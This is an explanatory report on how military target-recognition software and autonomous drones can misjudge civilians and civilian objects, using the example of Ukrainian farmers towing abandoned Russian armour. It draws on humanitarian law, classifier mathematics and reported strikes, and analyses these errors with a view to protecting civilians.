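# Unprecedented civilian activity and civilian objects that resemble military targets

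## Target recognition, civilian status and the scenes in question

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data, such as camera or radar images, and classifies them as tanks, radars, warships or other types of military interest. Armed forces use it to search imagery, to steer missiles and drones and, in some weapons, to select the target. Engineers design it around the equipment of an enemy army. Civilians in a war zone do things that its engineers did not plan for, and some of those things look military from the air.

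In July 2022 a Ukrainian tractor driver, Vitaliy Denysenko, towed a Russian MT-LB, a 1970s armoured personnel carrier, around a field at Mala Rogan in the Kharkiv region. Russian troops had left it there when they withdrew at the end of March. According to VOA's *Ukraine Celebrates Its Tank-Towing Farmers* (2022), this tow was a show for reporters at the launch of a postage stamp. Denysenko had already pulled the vehicle out with two tractors, after the army cleared the field of mines, and given it to the military. Other tows had no audience, such as the one on 1 March 2022, when Viktor Kychuk and some friends took a T-80 tank out of Slatyne, 13 kilometres from Russia, under shell fire.

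To judge the scene from drone footage, a machine would first have to identify the two vehicles. It would then have to work out whether the carrier was moving under its own power, whether anyone was inside, who now owned it, where it was going, whether the man at the wheel was a soldier, and whether destroying the carrier would benefit the attacker. A good image might settle the first two or three of these questions, but not the rest. Even people can misidentify the vehicles. Euronews' *Tug-of-war* (2022) captioned the same carrier as a "tank".

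No published study appears to have tested target recognition software on scenes like this one. The evidence is indirect and comes from strikes by human crews, weapon design, laboratory tests on other images, and civilian machines that face similar problems.

### From sensor to attack

Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, breaks every autonomous machine down into the capabilities to sense, decide and act. A weapon's process has a few more steps. A sensor records light, heat, sound or radar echoes. Detection marks the parts of the recording that may hold an object of interest, and classification assigns each part a type. Tracking links the detections over time to give a speed and a heading. Finally, a person or a programmed rule decides whether to attack.

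The middle of the chain has a well-documented history in radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on synthetic aperture radar, which produces images in darkness and through cloud. The classical design, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993, had three stages. The first quickly discarded background that plainly held no target. The second separated real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter. The third measured features of each remaining region, such as its outline and its points of strong reflection, to identify the target's category or even its specific model. Researchers now usually group the first two stages under the term "detection".

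The output is a set of positions, each with a category. For Denysenko's field, it can include a carrier and, if the fixed list of classes has one, a tractor, but it cannot record that one is towing the other. Zhou and colleagues also define the task for single still images, so only tracking could show that the two vehicles are moving together.

Boulanin explains that many systems classify objects by comparing patterns in the raw data with example patterns in memory. The comparison is mathematical, and its errors differ from human ones. In one experiment that Boulanin cites, software correctly classified an image of a lion, but labelled it a "library" after a change too small for the eye to notice. In another, researchers made images that no person could recognise, and the software classified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Both were laboratory tests that used specially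 made images and networks that are now old, so they don't establish much about how often software would misclassify a farm scene. They do show that a high confidence score is poor evidence that a human observer would agree.

Joshua Hughes, a legal scholar who examined deep learning for target recognition, saw a more basic problem, which is that such algorithms cannot comprehend context and can seem to work as intended when they do not. The first point is dated, since newer models take in images and text together and can describe a scene in words. The second still holds, because software that correctly reports "MT-LB" at Mala Rogan appears to be working even if it misunderstands the scene.

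### Three uses of the same software

The harm a bad output can do depends on who looks at the scene afterwards.

In decision support, the system shows its output to a person, as a box on a screen or a line in a list of suggestions. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the British non-profit Article 36, describes these tools as systems that "generate, identify or recommend targets for possible attack". Article 36 wants states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are rules for it. An analyst who sees the image may well notice that a supposed MT-LB is a tractor, but cannot do so if the system shows only a map coordinate labelled "MT-LB".

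Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, usually to a target that an operator has chosen. The operator judges the scene before the software takes over, so the software only has to keep tracking the same object. It could fail to do so, for instance by switching from the carrier to the tractor in front of it. If it succeeds, it will steer the weapon to the chosen object even if the operator was wrong to choose it.

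The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons that select targets themselves. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes decision support and "locking on" to a pre-defined target from this definition. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes whatever produces the right sensor readings. Boulanin's examples include the British Brimstone missile, the Israeli Harpy, which can circle over an area while it searches, and the French-Swedish Bonus artillery shell. The user does not choose the particular object the weapon hits and will probably not know it in advance. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it might make across the whole area and period of its activity. The user of a weapon aimed at armoured vehicles in Kharkiv region in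 the spring of 2022 would therefore have had to consider the farmers before launch.

According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly direct autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor. Using such a weapon among farm traffic would therefore be unusual. The ICRC also sees these practices becoming less restrictive, with more kinds of target and more mobile weapons.

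The line between the uses is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that target selection in military doctrine means narrowing a pool of candidates in several stages, and argues that even a truly autonomous weapon never does all of it. People have always done some of the narrowing, if only by deciding what the weapon should look for.

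### Target profiles

That human decision takes the form of a target profile, the set of sensed conditions that, when met, leads a weapon to attack. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) built the concept into a proposal for regulation. With guns, shells and ordinary bombs, a person fixes where and when force is applied, whereas a weapon with a target profile applies force to whatever matches the profile, which is its only definition of a target.

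A landmine is the simplest example. It is meant for enemy soldiers, but its trigger detects only weight. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, which includes children, cattle and cars as well as soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms. The organisation Article 36 draws this as two overlapping circles, one for the things the user intends to attack and one for the things that fit the weapon's target profile. The weapon may strike anything in the second circle but outside the first, because it cannot distinguish those things from intended targets. Article 36 adds that mismatches become more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more varied the objects it encounters.

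Designers can narrow a target profile so that fewer unintended objects match it, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose readings come out slightly wrong. A looser profile catches more bystanders and requires tighter control over where the weapon is used. Article 36 gives the example of a profile based on the heat of vehicle engines, which a commander uses against armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive. Tests on armoured vehicles alone would show that the weapon finds them, but the commander also needs to know what else it finds. At Mala Rogan the warm engine was presumably the tractor's, so a weapon with that profile might have hit the farmer instead of the armour.

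A profile produced by machine learning is harder to check in this way. Its false matches may not resemble the target in any respect a person would notice, so nobody can list them by thinking about what looks like a tank.

### Status and doubt in the law

Whether an attack is lawful depends on the legal status of the person or object attacked. The four provisions that matter most for the scenes in question are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states.

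Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain groups that fight alongside them. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

Airwars' *Civilian status in the Ukraine conflict* (2022), a lay guide from an organisation that monitors civilian harm, sets out the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation in hostilities, all of which must be met. The act must adversely affect one side's operations or capacity, or damage protected people or objects; it must cause that harm directly; and the person must intend it to help one side at the other's expense. A Ukrainian who accepted a rifle from the government in 2022 did not meet these conditions by keeping it at home, but did by firing it at soldiers. On the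 ICRC's reading, such a person regains protection whenever they stop taking part and loses it again whenever they resume. Some American and Israeli rulings treat the loss of protection as lasting longer.

Under article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 52(3) adds a presumption for cases of doubt, but only for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house or a school.

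The presumption in article 50(1) covers any person, but the one in article 52(3) does not cover an army truck or an MT-LB, which the ICRC would class as military objectives by nature, along with tanks and warships. A family fleeing in an army truck therefore gets the benefit of the doubt, but the truck does not. Under the second part of the test in article 52(2), attacking even a military vehicle must still offer a definite advantage at the time.

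Neither presumption sets a numerical threshold for doubt, and it would be a mistake to use the classifier's confidence score as one. A score of 97 per cent for "MT-LB" measures how strongly the software rates that label against the others it can assign. Legal doubt concerns who is inside the vehicle, what they are doing and for whom. A high score therefore does not remove legal doubt, although a low one may be a good reason for it.

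Some participants in the international debate have suggested giving weapons a second kind of profile, for things to spare, so that a weapon would not attack if it detected an ambulance, for example. Article 36 objects that this reverses the presumption. The law presumes that people and things are civilian until there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected signatures protects only those that display one. Denysenko's tractor carried no emblem likely to be on such a list.

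### The scenes, and two ways of misjudging them

The tow is an example of objects in an unexpected combination. Each vehicle is ordinary, and the meaning lies in the link between them. A second kind of scene has civilians inside military vehicles, or inside civilian vehicles of a type that soldiers also use. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon designed to target enemy soldiers' utility trucks, which similar trucks full of fleeing civilians would probably trigger. In a third kind, people hold ambiguous objects, such as a hunting rifle, a sickle or a camera. The last kind is ambiguous activity, in which people gather, dig or drive in a way that an observer could take for military work. The ICRC's example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is taking a direct part in hostilities if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain, though the two thefts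 might look identical on film.

All of these can lead to misidentification, which means attacking a civilian person or object in the belief that it is a military target. Harming civilians near a real target is different. For example, on 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia as a passenger train reached it, killing at least ten people. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (ICTY) found that the aircrew had aimed at the bridge, a legitimate objective, so the train had not been mistaken for a military target.

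A true misidentification followed two days later. NATO pilots looking for Serb forces who were burning villages attacked vehicles on the roads near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees on tractors and carts. The pilots flew at 15,000 feet or higher and judged the vehicles with the naked eye. NATO said afterwards that from that height the vehicles had looked military in size, shape, colour, spacing and speed, although on the cockpit video they looked like tractors. This was a human labelling error, in which someone took a tractor for a military vehicle.

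The danger at Mala Rogan is different, because an attacker could correctly identify the vehicle as an armoured personnel carrier and then wrongly conclude that it was an enemy vehicle, in enemy service and driven by an enemy. The farmer's own legal position depends on whether towing counts as direct participation in hostilities. Euronews wrongly called the vehicle a "tank", but the error had no legal consequence, since the law treats tanks and armoured personnel carriers alike for this purpose.

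Wrong labels and wrong conclusions need different remedies. Over Djakovica, where the label was wrong, a lower pass or a careful look at the video might have saved the convoy. The equivalents for software are sharper sensors and more varied training images. Over Mala Rogan, where the error was in the conclusion, a sharper image would only increase the software's confidence in the correct label, MT-LB. The usual accuracy tests would not reveal the error either, because they compare the label with the object and would count this case as a success.

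The distinction also matters for the ICRC's proposed treaty, which would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under that rule, the weapons could not target the civilians' utility truck. They could still target the towed carrier, because it is a typical military objective by nature, so Denysenko would have to rely on the ICRC's further proposal to keep such weapons out of places where there are civilians.

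## What a fixed list of classes does with an object that is not on it

A recognition system's class library is the fixed list of object types that it can identify. Engineers set the list when they build or train the software, but the sensor may also pick up objects of other types. A military list has a good chance of including the MT-LB, because the Russian army has thousands of them, and a much smaller chance of including a farm tractor. Depending on how its last stage calculates the result, the software may label an unlisted object as the closest type on the list or leave it out of the output.

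The evidence on this comes from weapons that Russia and Ukraine have used, from laboratory tests on everyday photographs, and from wildlife cameras.

### Known class lists

The best-known public list belongs to MSTAR, a set of radar images that American military researchers collected in the mid-1990s and that is still a standard test. It has ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the Caterpillar D7 bulldozer. A classifier trained on MSTAR can therefore identify a bulldozer, but it has no class for a tractor, a combine harvester, a bus or a car. Modern networks label more than 99 per cent of the standard test images correctly, but those images show only the ten listed vehicles, so the figure does not measure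 how the networks would handle any other object.

Armed forces publish less about their own lists. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to search drone video, began in 2017 with 38 classes of object. The Defense Department announced the number but not the classes. The Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian "military objects", David Hambling reported in *New Scientist* in 2023. He also reported that the drones had attacked vehicles on a small scale without human help.

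Adding more military types to the list does little to protect civilians. If all 64 types are Russian military equipment, any label from the list is wrong for a combine harvester.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

Part of one weapon's list of classes became public after a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators in August, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises their evidence.

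The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They could also read the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

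News reports name one of those kinds, the propane tank. According to investigators, someone programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would look for a propane tank to choose the exact point of impact. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

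Nothing in the published evidence suggests that the software mistook a person or a house for a propane tank, so the strike is not a proven misclassification. The case does show that the class library included a civilian object. A petrol station can become a military objective, for instance if an army refuels there, but it normally serves civilians and so gets the benefit of the doubt under article 52(3). Better recognition would not have helped the people at this station, because software that worked perfectly would still have steered an explosive into a tank of gas where people fill their cars.

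Sources disagree about which drones the readable code came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck the city, the Norwegian technology site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) to drones that had failed to explode, and Tom's Hardware to modules from both. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the *Times* article. A Ukrainian summary, ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, says only that the target was "probably" propane cylinders. Drones from the same campaign presumably ran the same code, but all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called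 the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

A class need not be a general type. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, explained in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* that an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees, with a picture to show what a warehouse looks like. Whether the drone attacks a military depot or a grain store then depends on which it sees first along its flight path.

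Low drone prices also give the attacker less reason to care about mistakes. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, argues that the number of drones would make up for even a hypothetical 25 per cent error rate in their algorithms. This argument helps explain why an army might use software that its own engineers consider poor, since it loses only a cheap drone with each mistake while others bear the rest of the damage.

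### Ukraine's target-selecting drones

Ukraine has tested similar weapons, and even less is public about what they can recognise. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones cut their communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and officially says it has no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement.

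A former minister has since contradicted that position, at least for tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, told *The New York Times* at the end of July that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The tests were strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the drone was not yet in mass production. Meduza adds that no deaths from these attacks have come to light.

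In other Ukrainian drones, the pilot and the software both play a part in choosing the target. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet drone can select its target without a connection to the pilot and can recognise "a Russian truck or armoured vehicle". An armoured vehicle has a distinctive shape, but a truck's shape does not show who owns it. Unless the software can make out markings, it can only classify a truck as Russian by where the user sent the drone. Far from the fighting, location is weak evidence that a truck is military. Of 13 Hornet strike videos that France 24's journalists examined, nine showed attacks more than 80 kilometres behind the front line, where civilian trucks are likely to use the same roads.

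The Bumblebee, from a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can also work with or without a pilot. The introduction to an interview in the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), says it picks out a specific target from a whole database and then locks on. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), the ministry says that its software distinguishes the silhouettes of military equipment and locks on when it finds the designated equipment or structure. At an air defence position, for example, it looks for the launcher or the radar. It also compares the geometry of objects to tell real equipment from decoys.

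A decoy also resembles something on the list without being it. Developers have a strong incentive to collect pictures of decoys, because the enemy puts them out to waste drones. Striking a harvester would also waste a drone, but nobody puts harvesters out for that purpose, so the incentive to collect pictures of them is weaker.

Kramer reported in *Enter the killer robots* in May 2026 that the Ukrainian ministry held more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos from surveillance and strike drones, and had begun to let companies from allied countries train models on them. Fedorov's aides said the technology was focused mostly on identifying military equipment, not soldiers. This avoids one problem, since a class called "person" would cover both soldiers and civilians. But drones film what their operators are hunting, so the videos probably show far more armour than farm machinery, and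 a network trained on them would inherit that imbalance.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. By October 2026, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units were flying an autonomous drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Such reports use "autonomous" loosely. The company is known for terminal guidance, and a gap in the class library matters much less when a pilot has already chosen the target.

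### How a harvester becomes a tank

A closed-set classifier can answer only with a class from its library. For example, one might have four classes: tank, armoured carrier, truck and car. A drone might then film a combine harvester from above. The machine is large and heavy, and its long pipe for unloading grain could pass for a gun barrel.

The last layer of the network gives each class a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into percentages. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

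p(class) = e^(score of that class) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Raising e to a power always gives a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the harvester gets a score of 4 for "tank" and scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the other three classes. The four powers of e are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 65.7. The share for "tank" is 54.6 divided by 65.7, or about 83 per cent.

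A different network might score the same harvester at −6, −8, −9 and −10 because the harvester resembles nothing on the list. All the powers are tiny (the one for "tank" is about 0.0025), but so is their sum, and dividing by it gives exactly the same percentages as before.

| Class | Scores, first network | Scores, second network | Softmax result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | −6 | 83.1% |
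| Armoured carrier | 2 | −8 | 11.2% |
| Truck | 1 | −9 | 4.1% |
| Car | 0 | −10 | 1.5% |

Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged because it divides both the numerator and the denominator by e^10, which cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the gaps between scores. A gap of 2 between "tank" and "armoured carrier" always makes the first about 7.4 times as probable as the second, whether the object fits both well or neither at all. Softmax thus discards the information that an object fits every class poorly. The 83 per cent means that *if* the object is one of these four things, it is most likely a tank. The harvester is none of them, and the output cannot show that.

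The classifier also cannot indicate uncertainty by giving every class a low percentage, because the percentages must add up to 100. With four classes, the highest must be at least 25 per cent, and it is that low only when all four scores are equal.

A stricter threshold for attack would not reliably protect this harvester. A 90 per cent threshold would exclude it, along with any real tank whose image was too poor to score that high. But if the raw score for "tank" were 5 instead of 4, the result would be 93 per cent, and the harvester would meet the stricter threshold.

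Adding a class works better. If the first network has a fifth class, "farm machine", and the harvester scores 5 on it, "farm machine" gets 69 per cent and "tank" drops to 26 per cent. Adding the class takes little work if somebody has the pictures, but it protects only the machines that the class covers. When the network sees a fairground ride or a mobile drilling rig, it will still divide 100 per cent among five wrong classes.

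Training makes the problem worse. For each training image, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. At 83 per cent the penalty is 0.19, and at 99 per cent it is 0.01. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the penalty unchanged, so training never directly rewards the network for giving low scores to objects that fit no class. In practice, the raw scores often carry some information about fit, and several methods for answering "unknown" are designed to extract it.

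In 2019, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved a more general result in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. ReLU networks, a very common type, are built from pieces that each behave like a straight-line formula. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one piece, where the scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the input. If the input grows tenfold, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of roughly 20, and the odds between the two classes go from about 7 to 1 to nearly 500 million to 1. As the input keeps growing, the confidence in one class approaches 100 per cent.

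A camera cannot produce such inputs because pixel brightness has a maximum. The theorem rules out the assumption that a network of this kind naturally gives lower percentages as its input becomes stranger, though it does not prove that any particular harvester will get a high one. The unrecognisable pictures in Boulanin's primer were an early sign of the same weakness.

### Detectors that can return nothing

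Not all recognition software uses softmax in this way. Many detectors, which have to find objects in a large scene as well as name them, score each class independently. YOLOv3, a widely used detector that Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi published in 2018, is one example. Such a detector asks of each region whether it shows a tank, then separately whether it shows a truck, and so on. The usual formula turns a single raw score into a percentage without reference to the others:

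p(class) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With independent scoring, the percentages no longer have to add up to 100. For the harvester's second set of scores, "tank" gets about 0.25 per cent and every other class gets less. If the detector reports only what exceeds 50 per cent, it reports nothing. For the first set, "tank" gets 98 per cent, more than under softmax. The comparison is only an illustration, because a network trained with the other formula would learn different scores. It still shows that independent scoring allows the software to report nothing for an unfamiliar object but does not ensure that it will.

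In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020), Akshay Dhamija and colleagues tested leading detectors on images containing objects outside their lists of classes. Despite being trained to ignore such objects, the detectors labelled many of them as listed ones, often with very high confidence. The tests used everyday photographs, not military imagery.

The harvester is safer if the detector reports nothing, because the weapon then has no target there to strike. For people near a real target, however, a missed object can be worse than a mislabelled one. Suppose a bus has stopped beside a tank, and "bus" is not on the list. The detector correctly reports one tank and omits the bus. Anyone watching the video can still see the bus, but someone who receives only a list of detections and coordinates cannot, and may judge the expected civilian harm to be zero. An autonomous weapon has only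 the detections to go by. A count of wrongly labelled targets would not include this error, because the target is identified correctly and the harm occurs near it.

Accuracy tests can hide the omission too, because testers usually score a detector on the classes in its library. If nobody has marked the buses in the test images, a detector that ignores every bus loses no points.

### Unfamiliar poses and backgrounds

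An object whose class is on the list can also be unfamiliar if it lies at an odd angle or stands in an unusual place. Researchers call all such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the system was trained on. Much of the classic evidence dates from 2018 and 2019 and comes from civilian images.

For *Strike (With) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues turned three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire engine, to many different positions and showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a strong image classifier of the time. The network misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses of objects that it recognised easily in their normal position. It also labelled a real photograph of a school bus lying on its side as a snowplough, with 92 per cent confidence. This is a concern in a war zone, where vehicles end up in ditches and drones view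 them from steep angles.

For their *ObjectNet* collection (2019), Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions on how to turn each object, where to place it and from which side to photograph it. Some of the pictures, for example, show ordinary chairs lying on a bed. The collection has 50,000 images of 313 types of object. On the 113 types that also appear in ImageNet, the standard training collection, leading networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own test images.

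Backgrounds can mislead a network even when the pose is normal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona gave the example of cows, which software recognised in a pasture but missed on a beach. They measured the effect with automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so a network can learn the background along with the animals. The classification error rate roughly doubled when the researchers tested networks on cameras that had supplied no training images.

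Military imagery has the same weakness. Weijie Li and colleagues found in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) that the ground around each vehicle in MSTAR correlates with the vehicle's type, an accident of how the images were collected. Networks use this correlation, so part of that 99 per cent accuracy comes from recognising the ground rather than the vehicle. Project Maven seems to have had trouble with changed surroundings too. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

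Newer models have closed much of this gap. In 2025, Daniel Bolya and colleagues at Meta tested their *Perception Encoder* on ObjectNet without training it on that collection. The largest version named about 88 per cent of the images correctly, and a version with about a twentieth as many parameters in its image network named about 72 per cent. A large model trained on billions of captioned pictures can mostly handle the poses and backgrounds that caused the networks of 2019 to fail. But software on a cheap drone has to run on a small computer, so the largest models' results are a poor guide to how well it would perform.

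In *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (2024), Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested were still brittle, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, but Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well. People also did well, but when the researchers shortened how long they could see each picture, their accuracy fell to about the level of the networks. An operator who has two seconds to check a drone's suggestion may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who has twenty.

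The models of 2025 had more trouble with familiar things that had been altered. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered images of well-known things, for instance by giving a dog a fifth leg, and asked leading models to count. The models tended to give the usual number, and averaged only about 17 per cent accuracy. Removing the background raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings had encouraged the usual answer. Later models may well count better, but the experiment shows that a model can recognise a thing without noticing what is different about it. That is relevant to a wartime farm, where people modify vehicles in ways that no catalogue shows.

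Even a perfect ObjectNet score would not solve the harvester's problem, because the correct name is always among the choices in that test. Models like Perception Encoder let the user type in a new list of classes without retraining, so it is easy to add "combine harvester" once somebody has thought of it. But in the standard procedure, the model compares the image with each name on the list and picks the best match. If the user types in only "tank", "armoured carrier", "truck" and "car", the model will give the harvester one of those four names, just as the old four-class network would.

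### A person and a tree

In an October 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm and boasted that it could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* recounts the episode while discussing *Known Unknowns*, a report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

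One demonstration cannot show how often such errors occur, and software from 2020 is old. The cause of the error is not public. The algorithm may have assigned two objects that were not on its list to the nearest class, or it may have used a class broad enough to include both. The example is telling because the company chose the video to advertise how well its product could distinguish objects. Its claim about vehicles may even have been true, since the error involved something that claim did not cover.

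Holland Michel's report is about errors that nobody has foreseen, and the article illustrates how such errors affect the people who use these systems. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the output until after the attack. The same applies to civilian machinery. An army that tests its software over farmland at harvest time can warn its operators about combine harvesters, but not about machines that were absent from the fields during the test.

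## A tractor towing a tank: right labels, wrong conclusion

A classifier can misidentify a combine harvester because nobody included harvesters in its categories. Tanks probably are included, and the software may well label a tank towed by a tractor correctly, but attacking that tank may still be a mistake.

### The tows of 2022

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a seven-second clip spread on social media showing a blue tractor pulling a Russian armoured vehicle along an unpaved road at speed while a man in civilian clothes ran after it. Farmers Weekly's *Ukrainian farmer uses tractor to ‘steal’ Russian tank* (2022) reported almost five million views and said the vehicle looked like an MT-LB, the type that Denysenko later towed. In *Ukrainian Farmers in Tractors Are Driving Away With Russia’s Armor* (2022), the journalist Noelle Wiehe thought it might be a BMP infantry fighting vehicle.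 An unnamed source told Farmers Weekly that a Russian soldier had got lost, climbed out and wandered off, while unconfirmed reports said the vehicle had run out of fuel.

Within days, tractors were towing more valuable equipment. The War Zone's *Ukrainians Citizens Are Taking It Upon Themselves To Capture Russian Military Vehicles* collected clips of tractors pulling a Strela-10 and a Tor-M2, both anti-aircraft missile systems, and a UR-77, which clears minefields with long explosive charges. Yacob Reyes (2022), in *Facebook post uses edited images of Ukrainian farmers towing Russian weaponry*, checked a collage of five tow pictures and found that four were doctored or came from other countries and years. The fifth, of a tank, could not be verified. Still, Snopes' *Is This Tractor Towing a Russian Jet Captured in Ukraine?* judged many of the tow images genuine.

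Only a few of the drivers are named. Denysenko gave the MT-LB away because it was no use in the village. Kychuk and his friends sent the regional military head a clip of themselves riding the T-80, which the official posted on YouTube. According to VOA, Kychuk also told reporters about abandoned equipment with its wiring cut out and its optics punched through. Neither man mentioned a request from the army.

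The tows resumed after Ukraine's counteroffensive of September 2022. 19FortyFive (2023) describes a video in which tractors pull and push a T-72B3 tank down a country road while Ukrainian soldiers film them and move their own vehicles out of the way. One tractor driver told an interviewer that he had wanted a tank for himself, but the army's 93rd Brigade "took everything".

In most of the clips the driver is anonymous and could be a soldier. Wiehe could not verify that farmers were driving. The War Zone wrote that some drivers might be civilians acting for the army or for local organisations, and that the army might be borrowing farm tractors to free its own vehicles for other work.

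Identifying the tractor does not settle the question either, because an armoured tractor can be military or civilian. *How a Russian Tractor Became a Military Target* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Ukrainian drone operators struck a Russian army tractor with makeshift armour and jamming equipment, which Russian forces were using to build defences. *Ukrainian Farmer Comes up With Novel Way to Demine His Fields* (CISR, 2023) describes a farmer at Hrakove who armoured a tractor with panels from Russian tanks and drove it by remote control to clear mines from his fields. A classifier with a class for armoured tractors would put both machines in it.

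### What a detector would record

No published test covers a tow, so we can only reason from how recognition software works. A detector might correctly label the T-80 at Slatyne but leave out the tractor because "tractor" is not in its class library. The tank would then appear to be moving under its own power. If the detector instead gave the tractor the nearest military label, the tow would look like a column of two armoured vehicles. People also mistake farm machinery for military vehicles. In June 2023 Russia boasted of destroying an advanced Ukrainian tank, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia bragged it blew up an advanced Ukrainian tank* (2023) reported that the video appeared to show farm machinery parked in a field.

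Even if both labels are right, a list of objects cannot record that the tractor is towing the tank. The software must also output the relation between the two objects, which engineers usually write as a triple such as (tractor, tows, tank).

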